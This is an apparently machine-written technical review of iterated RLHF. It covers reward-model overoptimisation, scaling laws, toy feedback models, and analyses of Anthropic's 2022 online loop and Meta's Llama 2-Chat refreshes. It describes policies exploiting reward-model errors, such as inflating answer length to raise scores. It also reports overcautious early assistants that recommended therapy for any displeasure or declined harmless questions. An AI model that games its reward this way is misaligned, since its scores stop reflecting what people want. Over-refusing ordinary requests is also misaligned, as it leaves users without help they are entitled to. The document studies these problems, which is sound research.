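# Convergence, oscillation and drift across rounds of iterated RLHF: what the reported runs show

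## Repeated RLHF and the three ways it can behave

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model on people's judgements of its outputs, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good output. It became popular as a way to teach simulated robots and Atari players without a hand-written reward, and language model developers later adopted it. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Deciphered* that the method assumes that what a user wants can be represented by a function that gives each response a number, and that a neural network can approximate this function from examples of people's choices.

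Developers often run RLHF several times. They collect judgements, train the model, collect judgements on the new model's outputs and train again. Over the rounds, the quality of the outputs might level off, swing back and forth or keep moving. Published runs give limited evidence about which happens, because few go past five rounds and most include only some of the measurements needed to distinguish the three.

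### One round

A round begins with a policy, the language model being trained to respond to prompts. Before the first round, developers usually train it to imitate demonstrations of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT policy then writes two responses to each of many prompts, and a person marks the better one. These marked pairs are the preference data.

Next, developers train a reward model on the pairs. This is typically another language model with a new output layer that returns a single number, the score of a response. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

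P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Because each response has just one score, the formula cannot represent a loop of preferences in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

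Last comes policy optimisation. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps, pushes the policy towards responses with high scores. Left alone it would push very far, so developers subtract a penalty. In the notation of Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, lightly adapted, the policy π maximises, for a prompt x and a response y,

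r(x, y) − λ log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the SFT policy, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours responses that the SFT policy would rarely write. The coefficient λ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls this penalty the main tool that practitioners use against the failure described next.

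### Why a single round overoptimises

The reward model is a proxy learned from a limited number of pairs, and a strong optimiser will find outputs that the model's errors reward. The policy usually improves by human standards for a while and then gets worse, while its score from the reward model keeps rising. Lambert distinguishes this overoptimisation from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on fresh ones from the same task. An overoptimised policy does score better on the proxy, even on fresh prompts, but the higher score no longer reflects progress towards the goal.

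*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they replaced the human with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled pairs of responses, and they used the labels to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with both the proxy and gold models. The proxy reward rose, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell.

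Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold reward after reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

with α and β depending on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n sampling, where one draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the form is R(d) = d (α − βd). The best-of-n curve passed a fair test: they chose it on data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then held in a new experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Bigger proxies and more preference data both raised the peak. Below roughly 2,000 comparisons, though, a proxy of any size learned almost nothing.

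Optimizing against a proxy reward causes two problems, which respond differently to fresh data. A proxy score is partly quality and partly noise, so selecting for high scores selects for both, and the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues interpret α as reflecting this effect. The second problem begins when the policy produces outputs outside the range that the training pairs covered. If longer answers were always better in those pairs, for example, the reward model will have learned to give longer answers higher scores, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues think this problem accounts for most of β and for the fall in gold reward after its peak.

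The KL penalty did not solve the problem in their experiments. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty acted like stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found the penalty somewhat more effective. With a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, a penalty of λ = 0.2 removed overoptimisation on its own but markedly reduced performance, while λ = 0.01 was enough when they also trained five reward models and optimised a cautious combination of their scores. In both cases, the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model works but does not enlarge that region.

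Later work has mostly confirmed the shape. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the same formula to direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods, which train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They had no gold model, so they used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward.

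The most recent refinement, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), accounts for the amount of data. It derives and tests a rule in which the best achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and M ran from 600 to 300,000. Because of the logarithm, that 500-fold increase in data raises √log M by only 40%. The rule also implies that the KL budget should grow no faster than log M, since moving the policy further would rely on information the data does not contain.

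This theory may not carry over to repeated training, because it assumes the pairs were chosen without any knowledge of which responses are good. In repeated training, the pairs come from a policy that has already trained on earlier preferences. Aouad and colleagues list that case as future work.

### The loop

If the trouble is that the policy has moved to outputs absent from the reward model's training data, the natural remedy is to collect preferences on those outputs. This is the reasoning behind iterated RLHF, and Wolf and colleagues set out the procedure. In each round:

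1. the policy from the previous round writes new pairs of responses;
2. labellers mark the better response in each pair;
3. developers retrain the reward model (a refresh), on the new pairs alone or on new and old together;
4. developers optimise a policy against the refreshed reward model, starting either from the SFT policy again or from the policy of the previous round.

The new reward model has data where the old one was extrapolating. But step 4 moves the policy again, to wherever the *new* reward model's errors are, so there is again a reason to refresh the reward model. The question is whether that reason gets weaker each round.

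Gao and colleagues made an early prediction. Take T rounds that together cover a distance d, each covering d/T. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/T)(α − β log(d/T)). The sum over T rounds is

d (α − β log d + β log T)

which is the one-round result plus a bonus of β d log T. The part of the shortfall that α captures, the selection of noise, stays exactly as it was.

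Taken literally, the formula implies that T rounds peak T times as far from the start as a single round, with T times the gain, so the gold reward would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, without limit. That is implausible, and Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds. They did not test the assumptions. The additive assumption also fails for a loop that restarts from the SFT policy each round, because the final distance is then just the distance of the last round.

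### Settling, oscillating and drifting

A quantity settles if its changes from round to round shrink towards zero. It oscillates if it keeps returning to earlier values, and it drifts if it keeps moving in one direction. These words apply to one quantity at a time, so in a single run the reward model's accuracy could settle while the length of the answers drifts.

A toy shows how little it takes to get each of them. It is an illustration only, with invented numbers. Suppose a trait of the policy's answers, call it q, has a preferred value of 10, and suppose each round sets it to

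10 − k (q − 10)

The minus sign represents overcorrection. For example, when answers are too long, labellers pick the shorter one in most pairs. The reward model learns that shorter is better but has no data on answers that are much too short, so the policy overshoots and makes answers shorter than the labellers prefer. The size of the overshoot is given by k.

If the trait starts at q = 18 and k = 0.5, it moves to 6, then 12, 9 and 10.5. Each round overshoots 10 by half as much as the one before, so the trait settles at 10. With k = 1, it alternates between 2 and 18 indefinitely. With k above 1, each swing would be wider than the last until something outside the toy model stopped it.

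Theorists have studied this kind of process as performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. The toy's update has the same form as a recursion in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), where retraining converges exactly when the feedback coefficient (here −k) is less than 1 in absolute value. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an even simpler example of endless oscillation. A model must predict a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Each retraining fits the last outcome perfectly, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0.

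Hardt also shows that a penalty can stabilise a loop of this kind. If we add a penalty to the toy with k = 1 so that each round lands halfway between the starting value, 18, and the value it would otherwise have taken, the sequence 2, 18, 2 becomes 10, 14, 12, 13 and converges to about 12.7. The oscillation dies out, but the loop does not settle at the preferred value. A KL penalty towards the SFT policy works in roughly the same way, so an RLHF loop can converge without reaching what people want.

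The preferred value may itself move, from 10 in the first round to 11 in the second, 12 in the third and so on, because labellers grow used to better answers or the developer rewrites their instructions. With k = 0.5 the trait runs 6, 13.5, 11.3, 13.9, 14.1, 15.5, 16.3, and then climbs by about 1 a round for as long as the preferred value does, which is drift. Similarly, in Hardt's analysis of changing environments, the effect of the starting point can fade even though the process has no fixed point to converge to.

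The first four values of that drifting run look like a shrinking oscillation, so someone who stopped there would probably report that the trait was settling in the low teens. It is just as easy to mistake settling for drift, because a trait that goes 18, 14, 12, 11 moves in one direction for three rounds even though it is settling at 10. The size of successive changes separates the cases. In Hardt's model with constant feedback, three consecutive values are enough, because the ratio of one change to the one before it gives the feedback coefficient. In the settling toy, (12 − 6) / (6 − 18) is −0.5. This method stops working once the target moves, and in the drifting toy the ratio is −0.63, then −0.3, then −1.17. Real runs also have noise from sampling and labelling, so three or four rounds are seldom enough to distinguish settling from the alternatives unless the designers know that nothing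 else changed.

The stricter definition of a stable point comes from Perdomo and colleagues, and Wolf and colleagues apply it to RLHF. A reward model is performatively stable if retraining it on the outputs of the policy optimised against it would leave it unchanged. Repeated retraining provably reaches such a point under certain conditions, but PPO generally violates one of them, because a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy.

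### What a run can measure

Nobody observes q directly in a real run. What developers have is a handful of partial readings:

- Own-batch accuracy is how often the reward model picks the preferred response on held-out pairs from its latest training batch.
- Next-batch accuracy is the same figure on pairs that labellers judged after the reward model was trained, with responses from the policy optimised against it. A large drop from own-batch to next-batch accuracy suggests that the policy has moved somewhere the reward model does not understand.
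- Gold reward exists only in simulation, or in tasks such as mathematics where an answer is right or wrong.
- The gap between proxy and gold reward measures overoptimisation most directly, with the same restriction.
- Human preference between versions comes from showing people the outputs of two rounds side by side. It needs no gold model, but it costs new labels every time.
- Traits such as length are cheap to count. Length is also the one Lambert singles out as the easiest to over-optimise, because average users prefer longer answers.

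The list omits proxy reward because reward models from different rounds don't score on a common scale. Only differences between a model's own scores are meaningful, so a 3 from one round's model can't be compared directly with a 4 from the next round's. Gao and colleagues had to shift all their reward models so that the starting policy averaged zero before they could compare them. Without some such correction, a rising curve of proxy reward across refreshes is close to uninformative.

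Accuracy looks safer and is the number developers can most easily report for every round, but it can also mislead, because it depends on how far apart the compared responses are in quality. Suppose that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that a reward model has learned the true scores perfectly. The model always picks the response with the higher true score, but the labeller sometimes picks the other one. At a true score gap of 2, the labeller picks the better response 88% of the time, so the model's accuracy is 88%. At a gap of 0.5 its accuracy is 62%, and for two equally good responses it is 50%.

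So accuracy has a ceiling that depends on the pairs. Suppose that in an early round 80% of the pairs have a gap of 2 and the rest a gap of 0.5. A perfect reward model scores 83%. Some rounds later, the policy has become more consistent, so its two responses to a prompt are much more alike and the proportions have reversed. The same reward model now scores 67%, although it has not changed.

A reward model with 65% accuracy might be poor, or might be nearly as good as the labels allow. Aouad and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to sample labels for 300,000 pairs from their gold model's scores, and 33.6% of the labels went against the gold ranking. The gold model would therefore have agreed with about 66% of them. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%, and their reward models' validation accuracy fell in the same range.

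How to interpret a fall in reward model accuracy between rounds depends on the kind of label noise one assumes. Coste and colleagues imitated human disagreement by flipping a quarter of the labels, regardless of how close the responses were. Under that scheme a perfect model always scores 75%, so a fall in accuracy would be evidence of a worse reward model. With Bradley–Terry noise, errors are concentrated in the close pairs, so the highest achievable accuracy falls as the responses in each pair become more similar. Human disagreement is presumably more like Bradley–Terry noise, since people do not often mistake a terrible answer for an excellent one.

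A falling accuracy curve alone doesn't show whether the reward model fits the policy's answers less well or those answers have become harder to tell apart. Developers can test the old and refreshed reward models on the same new pairs, so that both have the same accuracy ceiling. They can give a sample of pairs to two labellers and see whether agreement between people has dropped along with the model's accuracy. Or they can report accuracy separately for pairs that labellers called clearly different and pairs they called nearly equal.

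## Anthropic's iterated online RLHF, 2022

OpenAI refreshed reward models with new human labels before Anthropic did. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In some runs they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was still learning, each time on every label collected so far. Other runs used only labels on the original model's outputs. Fresh labels made little or no difference when the model continued stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, where labellers split 50–50 and 48–52 between the two kinds of policy. They seemed to help with summaries. Labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues note that training runs vary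 considerably and that repeating them with human labels is expensive. Their results are visibly noisy, with a policy trained on 60,000 labels beating one trained on 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts.

Continuous refreshing also made the labels harder to check, because some of a careless worker's answers might already have trained the reward model before the labelling company spotted the problem. The resulting summarisers copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, and labellers still preferred their summaries to ones written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copying because it was quick. They recommended collecting labels in batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trains.

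In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked that way on Reddit summaries. They trained four successive reward models on a growing set of labels, from 10,790 for the first to 64,832 for the last. It is hard to tell what the fresh labels contributed, because the team had no systematic plan for which policies to sample, and the later reward models also had better hyperparameters and cleaner data. Fewer than a quarter of the final labels involved a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

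Two results from their project help in interpreting Anthropic's. They trained policies against the third reward model with different strengths of optimisation and asked people to judge the summaries. As optimisation increased, quality rose and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Gao and colleagues later found the same overoptimisation curve in simulation, using a gold model in place of human judges. Most batches also included a fixed comparison between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones. A shift in the labellers' standards during the project should have changed the result of that comparison, but it stayed constant within noise.

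### Why Anthropic collected data from its best policy

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes the first RLHF loop for a general chat assistant covered in this report. Crowdworkers talked with 52-billion-parameter models and saw two possible responses at each turn. They chose the better response in helpfulness conversations and the *more harmful* one in red-teaming conversations, where they tried to provoke harmful behaviour. Anthropic began with context distillation instead of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations. Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with a long prompt showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The distilled model takes the place of the SFT policy used elsewhere.

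The case for iterated training came from tests of the reward model at high scores. In one test, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with both. The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. This happened later with larger reward models. The test probably understates the problem because, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, reward models trained on halves of the same dataset can share errors.

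In another test, Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold. The higher the threshold, the less often the reward model agreed with the crowdworkers. They offered three reasons: good responses may take more skill to tell apart, the dataset contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, which lowers the maximum accuracy on such pairs. More high-scoring data would help with the shortage but would not raise that maximum. They thought the shortage was the main cause of the weakness at high scores, and they designed the loop to address it.

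### The weekly loop

Anthropic trained the best policy it could and had crowdworkers compare its responses, which should fall in the high-scoring range where the reward model had little training data. It then added the new comparisons to all the old ones and trained new reward models and policies, repeating this cycle roughly once a week for about five weeks.

In each iteration of what Bai and colleagues call "online" training, they retrained the models instead of continuing to update the previous ones, and the policy started again from the context-distilled model. Wolf and colleagues later tested this choice in simulation. Restarting probably did more than the KL penalty to keep the policy from drifting. The penalty coefficient was 0.001 and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually lowered a response's score by less than 0.1. A score difference of 0.1 changes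 the predicted chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues said that the penalty might be completely unnecessary.

RLHF also lowers the entropy of a policy's responses, making them less varied. If Anthropic had used only the newest policy, crowdworkers would have seen an increasingly narrow set of responses, and the next reward model would have learned little about anything else. Anthropic partly offset this by deploying several snapshots at once, from different points in training and from different iterations, which also let crowdworkers compare the snapshots with one another. However, this made the rounds overlap. A week's comparisons could include responses from policies trained in earlier weeks, so there was no batch from the latest policy alone on which to measure next-batch accuracy.

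Anthropic collected its data in three stages, and the online comparisons came last. The first stage was a base set collected with the context-distilled model. The second used rejection sampling, also called best-of-n sampling, in which the model usually wrote 16 responses and the crowdworker saw the one that a reward model trained on the base data scored highest.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
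|---|---|---|---|
| Base: context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Online: successive RLHF policies | 22,000 | none | 67% |

### Why 74%, 70% and 67% are not three rounds

All three figures in the accuracy column come from the final reward model, which Bai and colleagues trained on all the data and tested on held-out pairs from each source. The column therefore doesn't show a reward model getting worse over three rounds. The 67% pools pairs from all five weeks of online collection, so the figures also can't show whether the reward model was more or less accurate in week four than in week two.

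Bai and colleagues took the decline to mean that better responses are harder to tell apart, which is plausible. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even a perfect reward model would be 74% accurate on pairs whose true scores differ by 1.05 and 67% accurate on pairs whose scores differ by 0.71. A fairly small narrowing of the typical gap would therefore produce the whole decline. Human agreement varies by more than these seven points. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with the researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest pairs and about 65% on the hardest, which were two samples from the same RLHF policy.

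Another possible explanation is that the reward model had fewer online comparisons to learn from, but this is unlikely to account for much. Doubling the data in the summarisation project added only about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and the rejection-sampling source had more helpfulness comparisons than the base source but still scored four points lower. A more serious possibility is that the policies had found responses that the reward model misjudged even after training on some of them. One could test this by training a reward model without the online data and scoring it on the same online pairs. A large gap between the two models would show that the fresh labels had corrected errors, while a small gap would suggest that the paired responses were close in quality.

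The final reward model also scored the online responses above the rejection-sampling responses, which in turn scored above the base responses. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because the online policies had trained against earlier reward models that learned from much of the same data. They would tend to score well with the final model whether or not people liked their answers more. The reward model also scored the policies' answers above those of professional writers, and Bai and colleagues caution that this may largely reflect overfitting. Crowdworkers preferred the policies' answers to the writers' too, but only 56% of the time for the helpful and harmless policy and 51% for one trained on helpfulness alone.

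### Where the reward model overestimated the policy

Human judgement of the policies is better evidence. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from the final online runs, and Bai and colleagues converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. One point of reward-model score equals 174 Elo points. The ratings rose substantially during training, but considerably less than the reward model predicted.

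Bai and colleagues considered three possible causes. First, in training the policy wrote only the final reply in a conversation that other models had conducted, whereas in the crowdworker tests each model wrote all the assistant's turns. Second, score differences may not add up, so if one snapshot beats a second by 2 points and the second beats a third by 2, the first may beat the third by less than 4. Third, the reward model may have overrated what the policy had learned to write.

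To separate the possible causes of the gap, Anthropic ran the reward model on the conversations from the crowdworker tests. Its predicted improvement came much closer to the crowdworkers' verdict, so the change in conversations explained a significant part of the gap, though Anthropic gives no percentage. Anthropic then recomputed the Elo ratings using only which response the reward model preferred in each pair, not the size of the scores. This made little difference, which suggests that adding up score differences was not the main problem. The remaining gap seems most likely to be overoptimisation, since the reward model was now scoring the same responses, in the same conversations, that the crowdworkers had judged.

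The snapshots, however, came from different points within the final runs, so they show overoptimisation growing as a policy trains against one reward model. One would need the same comparison for the policies of earlier weeks to tell whether refreshing the reward model reduced overoptimisation.

### The controlled comparison

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to policies trained only on the base and rejection-sampling data, but the comparison had several confounds. The online policy's reward model had about 20% more data and accepted conversations of up to 2,048 tokens, while the earlier one was limited to 1,024. PPO also reused each sample four times instead of once when training the online policy, which tends to make training more stable.

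Bai and colleagues removed these differences in a second experiment. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 base comparisons and another on an equally large mixture, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, on helpfulness only and with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. Bai and colleagues concluded that online training works and that the gain does not come only from more data or better settings.

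The result supports a narrower claim, that comparisons of better responses produce a better policy than the same number of comparisons of weaker ones. It is less clear that the weekly loop caused the gain, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which involved no reinforcement learning and needed only one reward model. A run on base and rejection-sampling data alone, also with 44,000 comparisons, would have shown whether the online data added anything. Without it, the whole gain could come from the rejection-sampling comparisons, although that seems unlikely because the online policies wrote better responses than the models that produced the base data.

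Changes in the crowdworkers are a further confound, which matching the size of the datasets does not remove. Bai and colleagues did not keep the same group throughout and expected that its quality had probably improved as the project went on. Later comparisons may therefore have had better labels as well as better responses. The prompts also differed, since each policy trained on the prompts from its own set of comparisons, supplemented with prompts written by a model.

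### When more harmlessness data would not have helped

Earlier in the project, many of the policies gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question. For example, a policy might recommend therapy or professional help if a user expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimised harmlessness and underoptimised helpfulness. Consistent with this, the policy's responses to red-teaming prompts scored at the extreme upper end of the range in the reward model's training data, while its responses to helpfulness prompts scored well inside that range.

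Helpfulness and harmlessness were in tension. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Harmlessness was also easier to learn, because a policy could score well by recognising and declining harmful requests.

Bai and colleagues saw that collecting more comparisons of these very high-scoring responses, the remedy the loop implied, might not work. If a flat refusal counts as the least harmful response, labellers will rarely prefer anything else, so new comparisons would keep rewarding refusals. The researchers wanted the policy to explain why a request was harmful, or even to talk the user out of it. But red-teamers chose the *more harmful* response at each turn and the conversation continued from there, so after the first turn the reward model's training data contained almost no thoughtful answers to harmful requests.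 The labelling instructions had to change, and Anthropic planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

In the meantime Anthropic trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which partly solved the problem. Some of the caution remained in the later models. One declined to say who the most beautiful person is, for instance, saying it was just an AI with no opinion on subjective matters. The fix may also have had a drawback. As the final policy trained, Bai and colleagues checked whether it gave higher probability to the responses that crowdworkers preferred. It did not improve on harmlessness comparisons, and they suspected that the large share of helpfulness prompts was the reason.

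This episode would be hard to interpret from a weekly chart of refusals. Refusals would presumably rise while the policies overoptimised harmlessness and fall once Anthropic changed the mix of prompts. This would look like half of an oscillation, but the fall would have come from the developers' decision. The five weeks of online collection also included no red-teaming comparisons, so the reward model received new data on helpfulness but still relied on older data for harmlessness.

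### Five weeks without a weekly record

Bai and colleagues proposed repeating the loop indefinitely, expecting progressively better reward models and policies. They also expected diminishing returns from RLHF once a policy's scores were high enough, and saw online training as a way to keep the reward model useful as that happened. Their results cannot show how these two tendencies balanced out, because they report neither accuracy nor human ratings week by week. They did not reach a point where another round stopped helping, and they trained the final models on all the data available near the completion of the paper.

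The weekly updates may also have changed the training data too little for five weeks to reveal much. If the 22,000 online comparisons arrived evenly, each week added about 4,400 to Anthropic's existing 96,000 helpfulness comparisons, or less than 5%. A reward model retrained on data that is more than 95% the same will probably change little from one week to the next. Small weekly changes could therefore result from the large share of old data, and would not show that the policy had stabilized.

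A weekly series would also have needed a way to detect changes in the labellers. The group of crowdworkers changed, and because Anthropic discouraged repetition, people who had done the task many times may have moved on to more unusual conversations. Their expectations may also have risen. Elo differences between models were smaller than in an earlier Anthropic experiment. Bai and colleagues attributed this mainly to a change in how the models sampled their responses, but they also suggested that crowdworkers had become used to better models. Such a rise in expectations would be the moving target of the earlier toy example. A fixed comparison, like the one Stiennon and colleagues included in most of their batches, would have helped to distinguish a change in the policy from a change in the labellers.

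Researchers still treat the 2022 paper as the main reference for Anthropic's use of the method. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) cites it for the claim that iterated online RLHF has been effective in Claude, the assistant Anthropic later released. The 2022 paper's controlled experiment only partly supports that claim, because it tested one data mixture on a research model and did not establish how much the later rounds added.

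## Llama 2-Chat's weekly reward-model refreshes, 2023

Anthropic's online comparisons added less than 5% a week to its existing data. In Meta's weekly loop, new data made up a far larger share. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes this loop, which produced Llama 2-Chat, the chat version of a family of language models that Meta released for anyone to download. The largest Llama 2-Chat model has 70 billion parameters.

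Thomas Scialom, who led Meta's work on Llama 2, told the podcast Latent Space in July 2024 that his team had no idea how often to retrain the models, or whether it needed 100,000 annotations or 10 million, because nobody had published those details.

### Fourteen batches and five versions

Meta began with supervised fine-tuning, for which its annotators wrote 27,540 demonstrations, and then collected 14 weekly batches of preference data. An annotator wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately and trained a reward model for each, because Anthropic had found tension between the two. When optimising the policy, Meta used the safety score for prompts tagged as risky and for any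 response that scored below 0.15 on safety, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

The batches grew as Meta added annotators and the annotators became faster. The table shows every third batch and gives response length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process and generate.

| Batch | Comparisons | Share of all comparisons so far | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
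| 2 | 17,072 | 75% | 171 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 36% | 163 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 25% | 212 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 18% | 251 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 18% | 259 |

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in total, 45% of them in the last three weeks. Even late in the project, a week's data was therefore large enough to change the reward model noticeably, although Meta diluted it somewhat by mixing in public preference datasets. If Meta's reward models had stopped changing from week to week, that would have been better evidence of convergence than the same result at Anthropic.

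Meta trained five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, from this data. That is nearly three batches per version, so a round of reward modelling was not the same as a round of policy training. Touvron and colleagues do not say which batches correspond to which version.

Up to V4, Meta optimised the policy only by rejection-sampling fine-tuning. For each prompt, it sampled K responses from the most recent policy and trained the next version on the one that the best reward model available at the time scored highest. After V4, Meta also ran PPO on the model produced by rejection sampling. It applied rejection sampling only to the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on the responses selected from it.

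Each version of Llama 2-Chat started again from the base model, just as Anthropic's policies restarted from the context-distilled model. Restarting probably did less to make the rounds independent for Llama 2-Chat, because each new version learned to imitate the previous version's best responses. Anthropic's earlier policies influenced later ones only through the reward model's training data.

### Meta's reason for refreshing, and the missing measurement

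Touvron and colleagues argue that as Llama 2-Chat improved, its responses became less like those used to train the reward model, and that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" when this happens. Meta therefore collected comparisons of the latest model's responses before training each new version.

Meta cites earlier work for its claim that reward-model accuracy can degrade quickly as the chat model changes, but does not publish a measurement of this for Llama 2-Chat. It could have measured next-batch accuracy, meaning each reward model's accuracy on the following week's comparisons, because it held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch. Testing each week's reward model on each week's held-out set would have produced a 14-by-14 grid of accuracies, with own-batch accuracy on the diagonal and next-batch accuracy beside it. With 1,000 pairs per cell, the standard error would be about 1.5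 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the quick degradation that Meta feared, but not a slow decline of a point a week.

Touvron and colleagues tested the final reward models on the pooled held-out sets. The helpfulness model was 63.2% accurate on helpfulness pairs, and the safety model was 64.5% accurate on safety pairs. Every batch contributed the same number of test pairs, so the first week's 5,561 comparisons count as much as the last week's 249,356. The accuracy figures are therefore averages over the policy's whole history and give little evidence of how well the reward models judged its latest responses.

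The closest thing to a week-by-week record of reward-model accuracy is a learning curve. Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on a growing dataset, adding each week's batch in turn. Larger models did better and accuracy was still rising at the end, so the team concluded that more annotation would help. But each batch made the dataset both larger and more recent, so the curve cannot show whether the gains came from fresh responses or would have come from more comparisons of the old ones.

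Meta also argues that, other things being equal, a better reward model leads directly to a better policy. This would follow if the reward model had become more accurate on the responses the next policy would write, which may differ from those in past batches. Meta refreshed the reward model because of that difference.

The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the need for preference data from the current policy, or a closely related one, as "not well documented". As support for this need, it cites Llama 2 and early versions of Claude, whose developers found several stages of RLHF useful. The support from Llama 2 is indirect because Meta did not publish results for a version trained on the same number of comparisons of older responses, which is roughly the control that Anthropic ran.

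### More near ties in later batches

The clearest change Touvron and colleagues report across the 14 batches is that the share of pairs annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose dramatically, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. They attribute this to the policy's improvement, since it is hard to choose between two equally good responses.

Such a change would lower the reward model's measured accuracy even if the model stayed the same, because accuracy has a lower ceiling on close pairs. Touvron and colleagues broke down the accuracy of the final reward models by rating:

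| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

With these accuracies, the same helpfulness model would score 70% on a hypothetical early batch with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its pairs in the four rows, and 62% on a late batch with those shares reversed. Reporting each batch's accuracy on pairs rated significantly better would have separated this effect from a real decline. Touvron and colleagues think accuracy on such distinct pairs matters most for improving the policy, but they report it only for the pooled test set.

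The rise in near ties might mean that the policy was settling. The two responses in a pair came from different variants of the model, so more ties mean that annotators found it harder to tell the variants apart. Meta also sampled responses from both the new version and the previous one for the next week's annotation, to check that the new version had not become worse. If ties became more common in those pairs, successive versions were getting closer in quality. Touvron and colleagues publish neither the win rates between successive versions nor the ratings for those pairs.

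Other changes could also have produced more ties. Meta asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move to more complex ones that would teach the model new skills. Touvron and colleagues found that reward scores were lower on the prompts of later batches, which they took as evidence that the prompts were harder. The falling scores alone could be mistaken for a sign that the policy was getting worse. Two responses to a harder prompt can also be nearly tied because both are poor.

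Less varied responses may also have contributed to the ties. Touvron and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each of 10 factual and 10 creative prompts at a range of temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words). Over successive versions, the model increasingly gave the same answer to a factual question even at high temperatures, though its responses to creative prompts stayed varied. Raters would naturally call two correct, nearly identical answers a tie.

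The group of annotators grew during the project, and the published data don't rule out a change in what annotators counted as "significantly better". Touvron and colleagues do not report a fixed comparison like the one Stiennon and colleagues used.

### Longer responses

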